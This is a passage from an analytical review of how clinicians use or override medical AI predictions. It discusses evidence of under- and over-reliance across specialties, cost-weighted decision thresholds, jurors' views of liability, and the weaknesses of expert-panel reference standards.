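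These results suggest that getting clinicians to trust AI more may not be enough. In the invented cases, giving the AI full weight fixes the first answer but makes the other two worse. Training would also have to teach radiologists to work out what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen, which is much harder than teaching them to trust it.

### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's score for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI should decide it. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and counted a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, the typical ratio implied by the radiologists' recommendations. The cost of a missed finding is unknown, so they repeated the calculation for values from $1 to $100,000. The results here are for airspace opacity.

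If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, since avoiding a few errors isn't worth a radiologist's time. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases. Even when it is very high, they should decide only about 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. Compared with radiologists reading every case unaided, this division reduces errors and saves about $4.90 per case.

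The division of cases would be very different for a rational decision-maker. As the cost of a missed finding rose above about $100, she would take a rapidly growing share of cases and use the AI's prediction in them. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because she would always reach the same answer in those and her time would be wasted. The advice against having radiologists and AI work on the same cases therefore follows from how these radiologists used the predictions, and better training could change it.

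The fact-checking experiment gave no such reason to hide the AI's scores, perhaps because people could search the web and their evidence overlapped less with the AI's.

### How firm the radiology results are

CheXpert is old, but Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles the commercial products that followed it. Their reply is reasonable for the products of that time, but it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to a much more accurate AI. Most of the harm came from uncertain predictions, and a better AI would presumably make fewer of them. Radiologists who still gave it little weight would then lose more by doing so.

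The cases were also retrospective, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and participants may have been less careful. The reply to this objection is more convincing, because the participants disagreed with the reference standard on about 19% of findings, the same share as the Stanford radiologists who originally read these X-rays for patient care. If the participants had been less careful, they should have done worse.

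Radiologists made the reference standard too. Agarwal's team point out that most of these findings have no definitive test, and that where one exists, doctors give it only to selected patients. They call their reference a diagnostic standard and don't claim it is the truth. When they repeated the analysis with several alternative standards, the average effect of the AI stayed small, from an improvement of 0.006 to a deterioration of 0.019.

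The AI's superiority is less robust. When the standard was the participants' own unaided readings, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them, rather than 78%. That standard isn't neutral either, because it favours the participants. But "the AI is better than most radiologists" partly means that it agrees with five specialists at Mount Sinai more closely than most radiologists do.

The size of the automation neglect is also less certain than its direction. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 take the radiologists' probabilities at face value, but a finding they rate at 70% may be present much more or less than 70% of the time. When Agarwal's team replaced each radiologist's stated probability with how often the finding was present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement. With these weights, the radiologist in the first invented case would end at 79% instead of 64%.

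Agarwal's team treats its results as robust to this change. The adjusted version fits the data less well, and radiologists still respond too weakly to the AI. But the large gap between their trust in themselves and their trust in the AI nearly disappears, so it seems safer not to quote 0.26 as a general measure of how much radiologists neglect AI. The division of cases doesn't depend on these weights, because the team calculated it directly from the errors people and the AI made at each score.

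Individual radiologists also responded differently to the AI. The estimated weights varied from person to person, and 48% of the radiologists did better with it. That percentage alone is weak evidence of real differences, since about half would improve by chance even if the AI had no effect on anyone. A reanalysis by Yu and colleagues, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits, so a hospital can't assume that junior radiologists need the AI and senior ones don't. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

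The radiologists did not learn after each case whether the AI had been right, and most took part only once. Months of use with feedback might correct the errors or entrench them.

### Dermatologists and endoscopists

Studies of other specialties usually count errors without calculating a benchmark, but two of them publish enough detail for a rough one.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience judged whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The researchers made the AI give the wrong answer for five randomly chosen images and truthfully told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate.

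*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus. The AI highlighted suspicious areas on the screen. Tissue samples had confirmed every diagnosis, so the reference standard is stronger than a panel's opinion. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, one made without the AI and one made with it.

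These figures are calculated from the counts in the two papers. A disagreement here means that the clinician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 64% | 69% |
| Correct with AI | 65% | 74% |
| AI alone | 79% | 85% |
| Disagreements | 1,953 | 310 |
| AI right in disagreements | 71% | 77% |
| Clinician switched when AI was right | 10% | 36% |
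| Clinician switched when AI was wrong | 14% | 29% |
| Reliance level | 11% | 34% |

Both groups would have done much better by accepting every answer the AI gave. On this crude benchmark, the optimal reliance level is 100%, and the dermatologists reached 11%. This gap is stronger evidence of underuse than a list of cases in which clinicians rejected good advice. The dermatologists knew how accurate the AI was but probably didn't know that they themselves were right on only 64% of these images.

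The way answers were scored could explain why the dermatologists seem to have switched more readily to wrong advice than to right advice. An answer between 41 and 60 on the scale counted as wrong whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who correctly leaned towards "benign" at 38, then moved to 43 after the AI said "malignant", therefore counted as having switched to a wrong answer, although they had only become less sure. By a finer measure, how far they moved the slider towards the AI's answer, the dermatologists followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice.

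"Blind trust" in the AI would have led to a net gain of 110 correct decisions, or 11%, rather than the roughly 16% that the paper on endoscopy suggests. The 16% comes from the 165 decisions in which endoscopists ended with a wrong answer despite correct AI guidance, but blind trust would also have lost the 55 in which they ended with a right answer despite incorrect guidance.

Some of the 165 errors don't show distrust of the AI. In 11 of them, the endoscopist's first answer was right and the AI agreed, but the endoscopist then changed to a wrong answer. As in the ear study, these changes probably reflect ordinary variation between two viewings of the same case.

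The endoscopists might have done even better than by always following the AI if they had considered how steady its highlighting was. The highlighting sometimes stayed steady for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered. It was steady in 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Flickering may therefore have been a useful reason to doubt the AI. When the researchers later asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

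More experienced dermatologists followed the AI less, and the same seems true of the endoscopists. The four expert endoscopists were right in 71% of decisions alone and 74% with the AI, while the other 18 improved from 68% to 75%. The experts lost their initial advantage because they accepted less of the AI's correct advice. Four people are too few to show what experts do in general, although the professors in the ear study behaved similarly.

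Both studies used artificial sets of cases. More than half the endoscopy videos showed cancer or its precursors, a far higher share than an endoscopist would normally see. The AI's errors on the skin images were unrelated to the images' difficulty, whereas a real AI tends to fail on particular kinds of lesion. The 79% and 85% that clinicians would have achieved by always following the AI apply to these images and videos, so a clinic can't use them to decide how often to follow its own AI.

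### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

Other studies report the opposite problem. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination. Each clinician saw nine of 45 real cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI estimated the likelihood of each disease.

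The AI was right in 75% of its 135 predictions. Jabbour's team picked out 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong and studied what clinicians did with them. One group saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Both groups saw the AI's other predictions.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
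| False alarms, where the disease was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, where it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the bad predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by ten percentage points, mainly because the clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have. Accuracy fell by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference.

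This shows that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't prove that clinicians overused the AI. The 28 predictions were right only 10% of the time, so clinicians who always followed them would have been right about 10% of the time. Clinicians' accuracy fell from 66% to 56%, less than a fifth of the way to 10%. This subset alone suggests that they gave the AI rather little weight. Even that may have been too much, depending on whether they could have recognised these predictions as bad and how much the AI's good predictions helped them elsewhere.

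Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the accuracy but changed the kinds of errors clinicians made. They raised fewer false alarms than without AI but missed more disease. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but clinicians also failed to give needed treatment about a third more often than without AI, a statistically significant difference. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew clinicians' attention to the other diseases.

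This matters for the division of cases in the radiology study. Agarwal's team used readings done without AI to estimate how radiologists would perform on the AI's uncertain cases. In practice, radiologists would soon realise that the AI had passed these cases to them, and they might start to miss more. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what people expect of the cases, and leave the question to later work.

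The highest rate of accepting wrong advice, 50%, comes from *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Its 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each read 21 short descriptions of invented patients, each accompanied by a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and then learned whether it was correct. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

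By the usual rule, this is severe overuse with a little underuse. But the participants distinguished correct recommendations from wrong ones better than the dermatologists or endoscopists did, accepting 84% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Their response was appropriate 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation and 48% if they had accepted every one.

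These comparisons are rough because the researchers didn't ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, so participants might have made some of the errors they accepted even without the AI. Rejecting a wrong recommendation also counted as a success even if the participant had no better answer. The researchers recorded 50 missing responses as rejections, so the figures may somewhat overstate how much advice, good and bad, participants actively rejected.

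The task was also unusual, since few hospitals would buy an AI that is wrong more than half the time. Both versions of the test began with four correct recommendations in a row, so it was sensible for participants to trust the AI at first. They got feedback after every case and could have learned to be more suspicious, but their reported trust fell only slightly over the session, and only in one of the two sets of cases. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

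### Underuse and overuse in the same person

A clinician can rely too much on some AI advice and too little on other advice by responding to all of it in much the same way, when some deserves far more weight than the rest.

Suppose a clinician switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of the type of case. The AI is right in 90% of one group of 100 disagreements and 20% of another group of 100. If the clinician can tell which group a case belongs to, the best policy is to always follow the AI in the first group and never in the second. The clinician instead follows it in 70 too few cases in the first group and 30 too many in the second. A researcher would report underuse after studying only the first group and overuse after studying only the second.

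The radiologists come close to this pattern. They moved too little towards the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and they raised their probability estimates after its uncertain predictions, even when they should have lowered them. The dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its advice, both correct and wrong. Because the dermatologists followed the AI so rarely, more trust would reduce their reliance loss, but it wouldn't help them recognise when to follow it.

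The mix of cases therefore goes a long way towards determining what a study finds.

| Participants | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Unaided answer on the same case | Comparison in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Not applicable (AI gave probabilities) | Yes, for 68 of 227 | Correct use of the evidence, and the best division of cases |
| Dermatologists | 21% | Yes | Counts of errors |
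| Endoscopists | 15% | Yes | Counts of errors |
| Clinicians treating respiratory failure | 90% of those analysed | No | Clinicians without AI |
| Mostly nurses | 52% | No | Counts of errors |

The two studies in which the AI was usually right found mainly underuse, and the two in which it was usually wrong found mainly overuse. One would expect this even if all these clinicians treated AI advice the same way, because people can reject good advice only when they receive it. The studies therefore can't show whether dermatologists are more sceptical of AI than nurses.

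Only the radiology study calculates what a decision-maker with the same information should have done. It supports the claim that clinicians give AI too little weight, but leaves real doubt about the size of the shortfall. The dermatologists and endoscopists fell well short of a simpler benchmark, the accuracy they would have reached by accepting all of the AI's advice. That benchmark assumes they had no information beyond the image or video. In a clinic, they could also question and examine the patient and read their records, which might justify rejecting some of the advice they rejected.

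## When is an override right although it lowers measured accuracy?

Measured accuracy counts every error equally, but in a clinic one kind of error may hurt the patient far more than another. The clinician may also know something that the software doesn't, or the patient may not want what the AI recommends. In each of these cases, a clinician can be right to override the AI even if the override lowers their measured accuracy. Clinicians may also override or follow an AI to save time or avoid a lawsuit, which is harder to defend.

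### Errors with different costs

Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of a disease, and missing it is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. An AI that gives the more likely answer for each patient will classify all 100 as healthy.

| | Right decisions | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody, as the AI advises | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 × 9 = 180 |
| Treat everybody | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 × 1 = 80 |

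A clinician who treats everybody overrides the AI 100 times. Accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, but total harm falls by more than half. This better policy would count as an error under an accuracy benchmark, and its 80 rejections of correct advice would count as under-reliance under the usual rule.

If the probability of disease is p, leaving a patient untreated costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and treating them costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Treatment is therefore better when:

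p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This rearranges to:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Here it is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so patients with a 20% risk should have the treatment.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. A clinician who orders a test after the AI has recommended treatment may therefore be right, even if the patient turns out to have the disease and the log records an override.

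In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare prediction models by their consequences instead of their accuracy. It uses a score called net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines as:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The first term is the share of all patients who have the disease and are treated. The second is the share who are treated unnecessarily, multiplied by the odds at the action threshold (w), which measure how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss. At a threshold of 10%, w is 10/90, or one ninth. Treating everybody in the example scores 0.20 − 0.80/9, or about 0.11, and treating nobody scores 0. Treating everybody is worth as much as finding about 11 sick people per 100 patients with no false alarms.

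Even when a missed case is worse than a false alarm, an override isn't always justified, because the software may already allow for the difference. In the example, the clinician and the AI disagree only because the AI turned a 20% risk into the answer "healthy". If it flagged everyone above 10%, they would agree. The suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt flagged patients at 2%, a reasonable threshold for action if a missed case is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. A clinician who adds their own caution to such a low threshold counts the harm of a missed case twice.

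The harm of a missed case is also easy to overstate when the AI predicts an event rather than a disease. *The threshold model revisited* warns that the classic threshold doesn't apply when the disease is defined by the outcomes that treatment should prevent, because the calculation then counts those outcomes twice. A missed case should count only for the harm that treatment would have prevented. If treatment prevents a third of the harm in the example, a miss counts for 3 units instead of 9, and the threshold rises to 25%. Treating nobody then causes 60 units of avoidable harm and treating everybody still causes 80, so the AI's advice was right.

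### Cautious doctors in the emergency department

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) provides real data on this trade-off. The study covered 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home, and the researchers compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple risk score based on nine characteristics such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome, meaning they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

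These are approximate figures per 100 patients, calculated from the published rates. The last three columns give the total harm under three assumptions about how bad a miss is, counting an unnecessary admission as 1 unit of harm.

| Who is admitted | Right decisions | Wrongly sent home | Admitted unnecessarily | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 9 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
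| Patients the doctors chose | 55 | 0.4 | 44 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| Patients with a score above 2 | 66 | 1.3 | 33 | 34 | 44 | 58 |
| Patients with a score above 7 | 79 | 11 | 9 | 21 | 111 | 236 |

Admitting only patients with a score above 7 gives the highest accuracy, 24 points above the doctors'. It also sends home about 11 patients in every 100 who go on to have a bad outcome. If sending such a patient home is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the doctors' decisions were better than this rule, even though the rule would come out ahead on an accuracy benchmark.

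The doctors' caution is harder to defend when compared with the rule that admits patients who score above 2. The doctors do better than this rule only if a miss is at least 13 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Because the published rates are rounded, that threshold could be anywhere from 9 to 26. The greater harm of a miss can therefore justify rejecting the most accurate rule without justifying the doctors' own decisions.

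### What clinicians know and the AI doesn't

The doctors may have had reasons beyond caution. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score doesn't include them. A patient's record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask the patient. Similarly, an AI given only a scan lacks the clinical history, which slightly improved radiologists' accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment.

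Alur and colleagues devised a test for whether such information affects decisions. They matched patients into pairs with the same values on all nine characteristics. If doctors have no other useful information, it is a matter of chance which patient in a pair they judge correctly. Swapping the two decisions should then improve the results as often as it worsens them. Statisticians write this assumption as:

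Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

X stands for the nine characteristics, Ŷ for the doctor's decision and Y for the outcome. The formula means that, once X is known, the decision adds no information about the outcome. To test this, a computer swaps the decisions in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, counts the errors, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the doctors probably knew something that isn't in X.

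In 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the doctors' decisions for the two patients would have worsened the results in 42 pairs and improved them in only 2. In the other 956, a swap would not have changed the number of errors, because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Chance is very unlikely to explain a split of 42 to 2. The result also doesn't depend on how serious each kind of error is, because each of those 42 swaps would turn two right decisions into one miss and one unnecessary admission.

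One objection is that admission may itself affect the outcome. A specialist might perform an urgent procedure on an admitted patient whose bleeding would have stopped at home, and the emergency doctor would seem to have correctly predicted the need for it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes. The risk is smaller here than in many hospitals, because emergency doctors don't choose who has the procedure and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back.

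The result also applies only to the nine characteristics. An AI that used the whole record might already take the blood thinners into account, and the doctors' advantage could shrink or disappear.

Clinicians who have extra information may still use it poorly. Alur and colleagues give an example in which an outcome depends on two variables. The algorithm uses only the first, but precisely, while the expert uses both but responds only to whether each is high or low, with some random error. The expert's predictions contain information that no algorithm could get from the first variable alone, yet they can be much less accurate than the algorithm's.

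Clinician A, from the earlier example of 1,000 scans, has the same problem. The AI is expected to have been wrong in 44 of the 100 cases A overrode and 66 of the other 900. A's overrides therefore carry a lot of information about when the AI is wrong, and A could pass a test like this one despite doing worse than someone who never overrode the AI.

A hospital could use such information without giving the clinician the last word. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur and others, 2024), a follow-up paper, argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm a hospital could feasibly use, rather than whether people outperform the algorithm on average. In A's case, an override could serve as a warning that prompts the AI to send the scan to a second reader.

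A hospital could test overrides directly by matching patients to whom the AI gave the same score. Matching on everything the AI sees is much harder, since no two scans are identical. Alur and colleagues suggest training one model with the clinician's decision and another without it, then checking which predicts new cases better.

### Patients who want different things

Two patients with the same risk may need different treatment. Suppose both have a 20% risk of a disease and the AI recommends treatment for anyone above 10%. The first patient considers a missed case nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, so the recommendation suits him. The second worries more about side effects and considers a missed case only three times as bad, so her treatment threshold is 25% and she is better off untreated. If she turns out to have the disease, as one in five such patients will, an audit will show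 that her clinician rejected correct advice.

*The threshold model revisited* points out that the original threshold model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* considers both the probability of disease and how patients value their current health. A patient who already feels very ill may accept a risky treatment that a healthier person with the same probability of disease would refuse.

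Patients' preferences can justify rejecting a recommendation to treat, but not rejecting a diagnosis, because whether a skin lesion is malignant doesn't depend on what the patient wants. The researchers asked the dermatologists in the previous section only for a diagnosis, so preferences can't explain why they rejected so much correct advice.

Doctors' organisations see patients' preferences as a lasting reason to leave decisions to physicians. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society that holds physicians responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals and circumstances. It also reports an opposing *JAMA* article, which argues that AI alone will probably provide better care in "cognitive medical functions" than physicians will, whether or not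 they use AI. The *JAMA* article's authors include the chief executive of Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla.

Even if an AI's answers were more accurate, someone would still need to find out what the patient wants, though a language model could ask the patient too. A clinician has the strongest reason to override when they have discussed the choice with the patient and the AI's recommendation doesn't reflect that conversation. The reason is much weaker if the clinician is only guessing what the patient would prefer.

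### Clinicians' time and the risk of a lawsuit

Clinicians' time matters, as the delegation threshold calculations showed, so dismissing an alert can be right if checking it would delay care for a sicker patient. Legal risk is different because a decision that protects the clinician may not help any patient.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied this risk with mock jurors and two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it,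 and some participants also learned its error rates.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when a radiologist missed an abnormality the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too. But agreeing with the AI gave radiologists little protection. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that jurors were as likely to side with the radiologist when there was no AI as when the AI had made the same mistake.

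Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense because if most of an AI's flags are false alarms, dismissing one is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Jurors who don't know the error rate have only one example to judge from, and in that example the AI was right.

A second study, with 282 jurors, also used the brain-bleed case. The AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had rejected the flag. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 52.9% if the radiologist had read it twice. It says the first group penalised doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" the AI, although these radiologists had rejected the AI's finding. The share without AI was 56.3%, which presumably comes from the earlier study,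 since Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* mentions only two groups in the second.

The patient's injury was the same in both groups, and the second reading did not correct the mistake, so the jurors were judging how careful the radiologist seemed. A second reading might catch some errors in practice, but hospitals could adopt it for legal protection even if it caught very few.

Lawsuits also distort the view of overrides, because patients rarely sue over one that turned out well. Even under the best policy in the three-band example, any of the 30 overrides in which the AI was right could lead to a lawsuit. Hindsight also makes the clinician look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even lay jurors can see it, so they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

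### Pressure in both directions

Legal scholars originally expected the law to make doctors wary of unusual AI advice. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues argued in 2019 that doctors take a legal risk if they reject an AI's recommendation of standard care, or if they follow its recommendation of nonstandard care and the patient is harmed.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer for whom an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate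 Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
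| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of the standard dose also departs from usual care, but one can isolate the effect of the AI by comparing doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, American adults gave doctors who chose the standard dose a score of 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the nonstandard dose. Departing from standard care lowered the score by only 0.68 points, so in this scenario respondents judged going against the AI more harshly than going against usual practice.

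By 2023, the penalty for going against the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size, although Tacconelli and colleagues rightly stress that the overall pattern held. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed. The ratings also can't predict what a court would decide, because they came from individuals who judged one invented case without hearing rival experts or discussing a verdict. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents.

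The experiments suggest that radiologists have a legal reason to act on a flag even when they believe it is false. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which clinicians order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. But radiologists have little legal reason to trust the AI when it finds nothing, because agreeing with it didn't clearly protect anyone in the first jury study. Fear of lawsuits may therefore lead radiologists to overuse the AI's positive results and underuse its negative ones.

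Both responses lead to more tests. Suppose that a miss is nine times as bad for the patient as a false alarm, so the right threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss would also bring the clinician legal trouble as bad as 10 false alarms, the clinician's own threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Patients with a risk between 5% and 10% will then get tests or treatment they would be better off without.

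The law could also discourage good overrides of treatment advice. Tobia and colleagues describe a doctor who is extremely confident that an AI's recommendation of standard care will harm a particular patient. Accepting the recommendation would be legally safer, but the doctor should reject it if harm is likely enough.

In the AMA's 2026 survey, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would increase physicians' trust in and use of AI (AMA, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026). In November 2026, the association decided to campaign for laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Such laws would reduce the pressure on radiologists to act on flags they believe are false, but a law that protected every override would also protect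 careless ones. Telling juries the AI's error rate seems a more modest remedy, since they could still hold a negligent radiologist responsible.

### Building costs into the benchmark

Researchers using Guo and colleagues' framework can score decisions by net benefit instead of the number of correct answers. The rational decision-maker then picks the action with the least expected harm to the patient, and a clinician's losses show how much harm their overrides caused or prevented. This calculation should exclude the clinician's legal costs, which may explain why a clinician follows or rejects advice but don't make the decision better for the patient.

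It is difficult to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Analysts often respond by using a range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* chose in advance a range of 5% to 30% for the probability of cancer at which a cell sample should go to an expert or for further tests. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% about 2.3 times as much.

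*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes a way to combine net benefit across a range of thresholds into one figure. This figure is convenient for ranking models, but it can hide important disagreements within the range. In the emergency departments, admitting patients with a score above 2 was slightly better than the doctors' decisions when a miss was weighted at 9 units, and slightly worse when it was weighted at 20. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* lists the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds, which is more informative. If the better choice changes within the plausible range, the study can't establish whether the clinicians underused the advice.

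Researchers should also choose the range of relative harms before they look at the overrides. At a risk of 20%, treatment is right only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, so researchers who infer that ratio from the clinician's decision can justify either choice. Agarwal and colleagues partly did this in the X-ray experiment when they used the radiologists' own recommendations to estimate how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Their calculation can still show which readings were inconsistent with that ratio, but not whether radiologists in general recommend too much follow-up.

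Some overrides are hard to excuse even when nobody knows how to weigh missed treatment against unnecessary treatment. If a clinician treats patients with a 15% risk but leaves others with a 30% risk untreated, no single weighting justifies both decisions. The clinician would need to name something the risk estimate leaves out, such as a drug the patient takes or a treatment the patient has refused. A note written at the time of the override would be much better evidence of this than an explanation given after the outcome is known.

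## How can anyone tell whether the clinician or the AI was right?

Every benchmark so far needs an answer key, which researchers have to build from other doctors' opinions, from tests that only some patients had, or from outcomes that treatment may have changed. An error in the key can make a good override look like a mistake or a bad one look correct.

### Expert panels

Many conditions have no definitive test, so researchers ask several experts to judge each case, usually separately. They then take the majority answer, average the experts' probability estimates, or have the experts discuss the cases they disagree on.

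A panel of experts is good at removing random errors. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five experts, it is right about 94% of the time. But if all the experts share a habit that leads them to the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong too, and adding more experts with the same habit won't help.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a certain faint shadow, and 40 of these 100 patients have the disease. The panel calls all 100 diseased. Radiologist P, who trained at the same hospital, does the same, while radiologist Q calls them all healthy. Everyone is right about the other 900 scans.

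| | Answers that match the panel | Answers that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist P | 1,000 | 940 |
| Radiologist Q | 900 | 960 |

The panel ranks the two radiologists in the wrong order. An AI that learned from reports written at the panel's hospital would probably share P's habit. If Q overrode it on all 100 shadows, a study that used the panel's answers would count 100 bad overrides, although 60 of them were right. The choice of experts mattered in the chest X-ray experiment, where a different reference standard removed the AI's lead over most of the radiologists.

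Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting experts from several hospitals and hiding the AI's answers from them. Giving the panel information that arrived later, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up, helps even more, because it can contradict judgments the experts make out of shared habit. But hindsight can sway the experts. The panel can then establish whether the patient had cancer, but not whether a good radiologist should have noticed it at the time.

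Some researchers drop the cases on which their experts disagree, as in the ear study. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the difficult cases, which may be the ones where clinicians have the best reasons to override the AI. Researchers could instead keep these cases and score a three-to-two vote for disease as a 60% probability. This reflects the experts' uncertainty better, but the share of experts who vote for a disease doesn't necessarily equal the patient's chance of having it.

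### Patients whom nobody tested

A biopsy or scan could correct a panel's judgment, but often only the patients whom a clinician chose to test have one. This problem, called selective verification, also limited the follow-up scans in the pulmonary embolism study.

Suppose an AI flags 100 patients as having a disease, and clinicians reject every flag. Later, 20 of these patients have a scan, and 12 of the scans show the disease. Nobody scans the other 80, so the AI could have been right about as few as 12 of the 100 patients, if the other 80 are all healthy, or as many as 92, if they all have the disease. The 60% rate among the scanned patients is a poor guide to the rest, because doctors tend to scan people who are getting worse.

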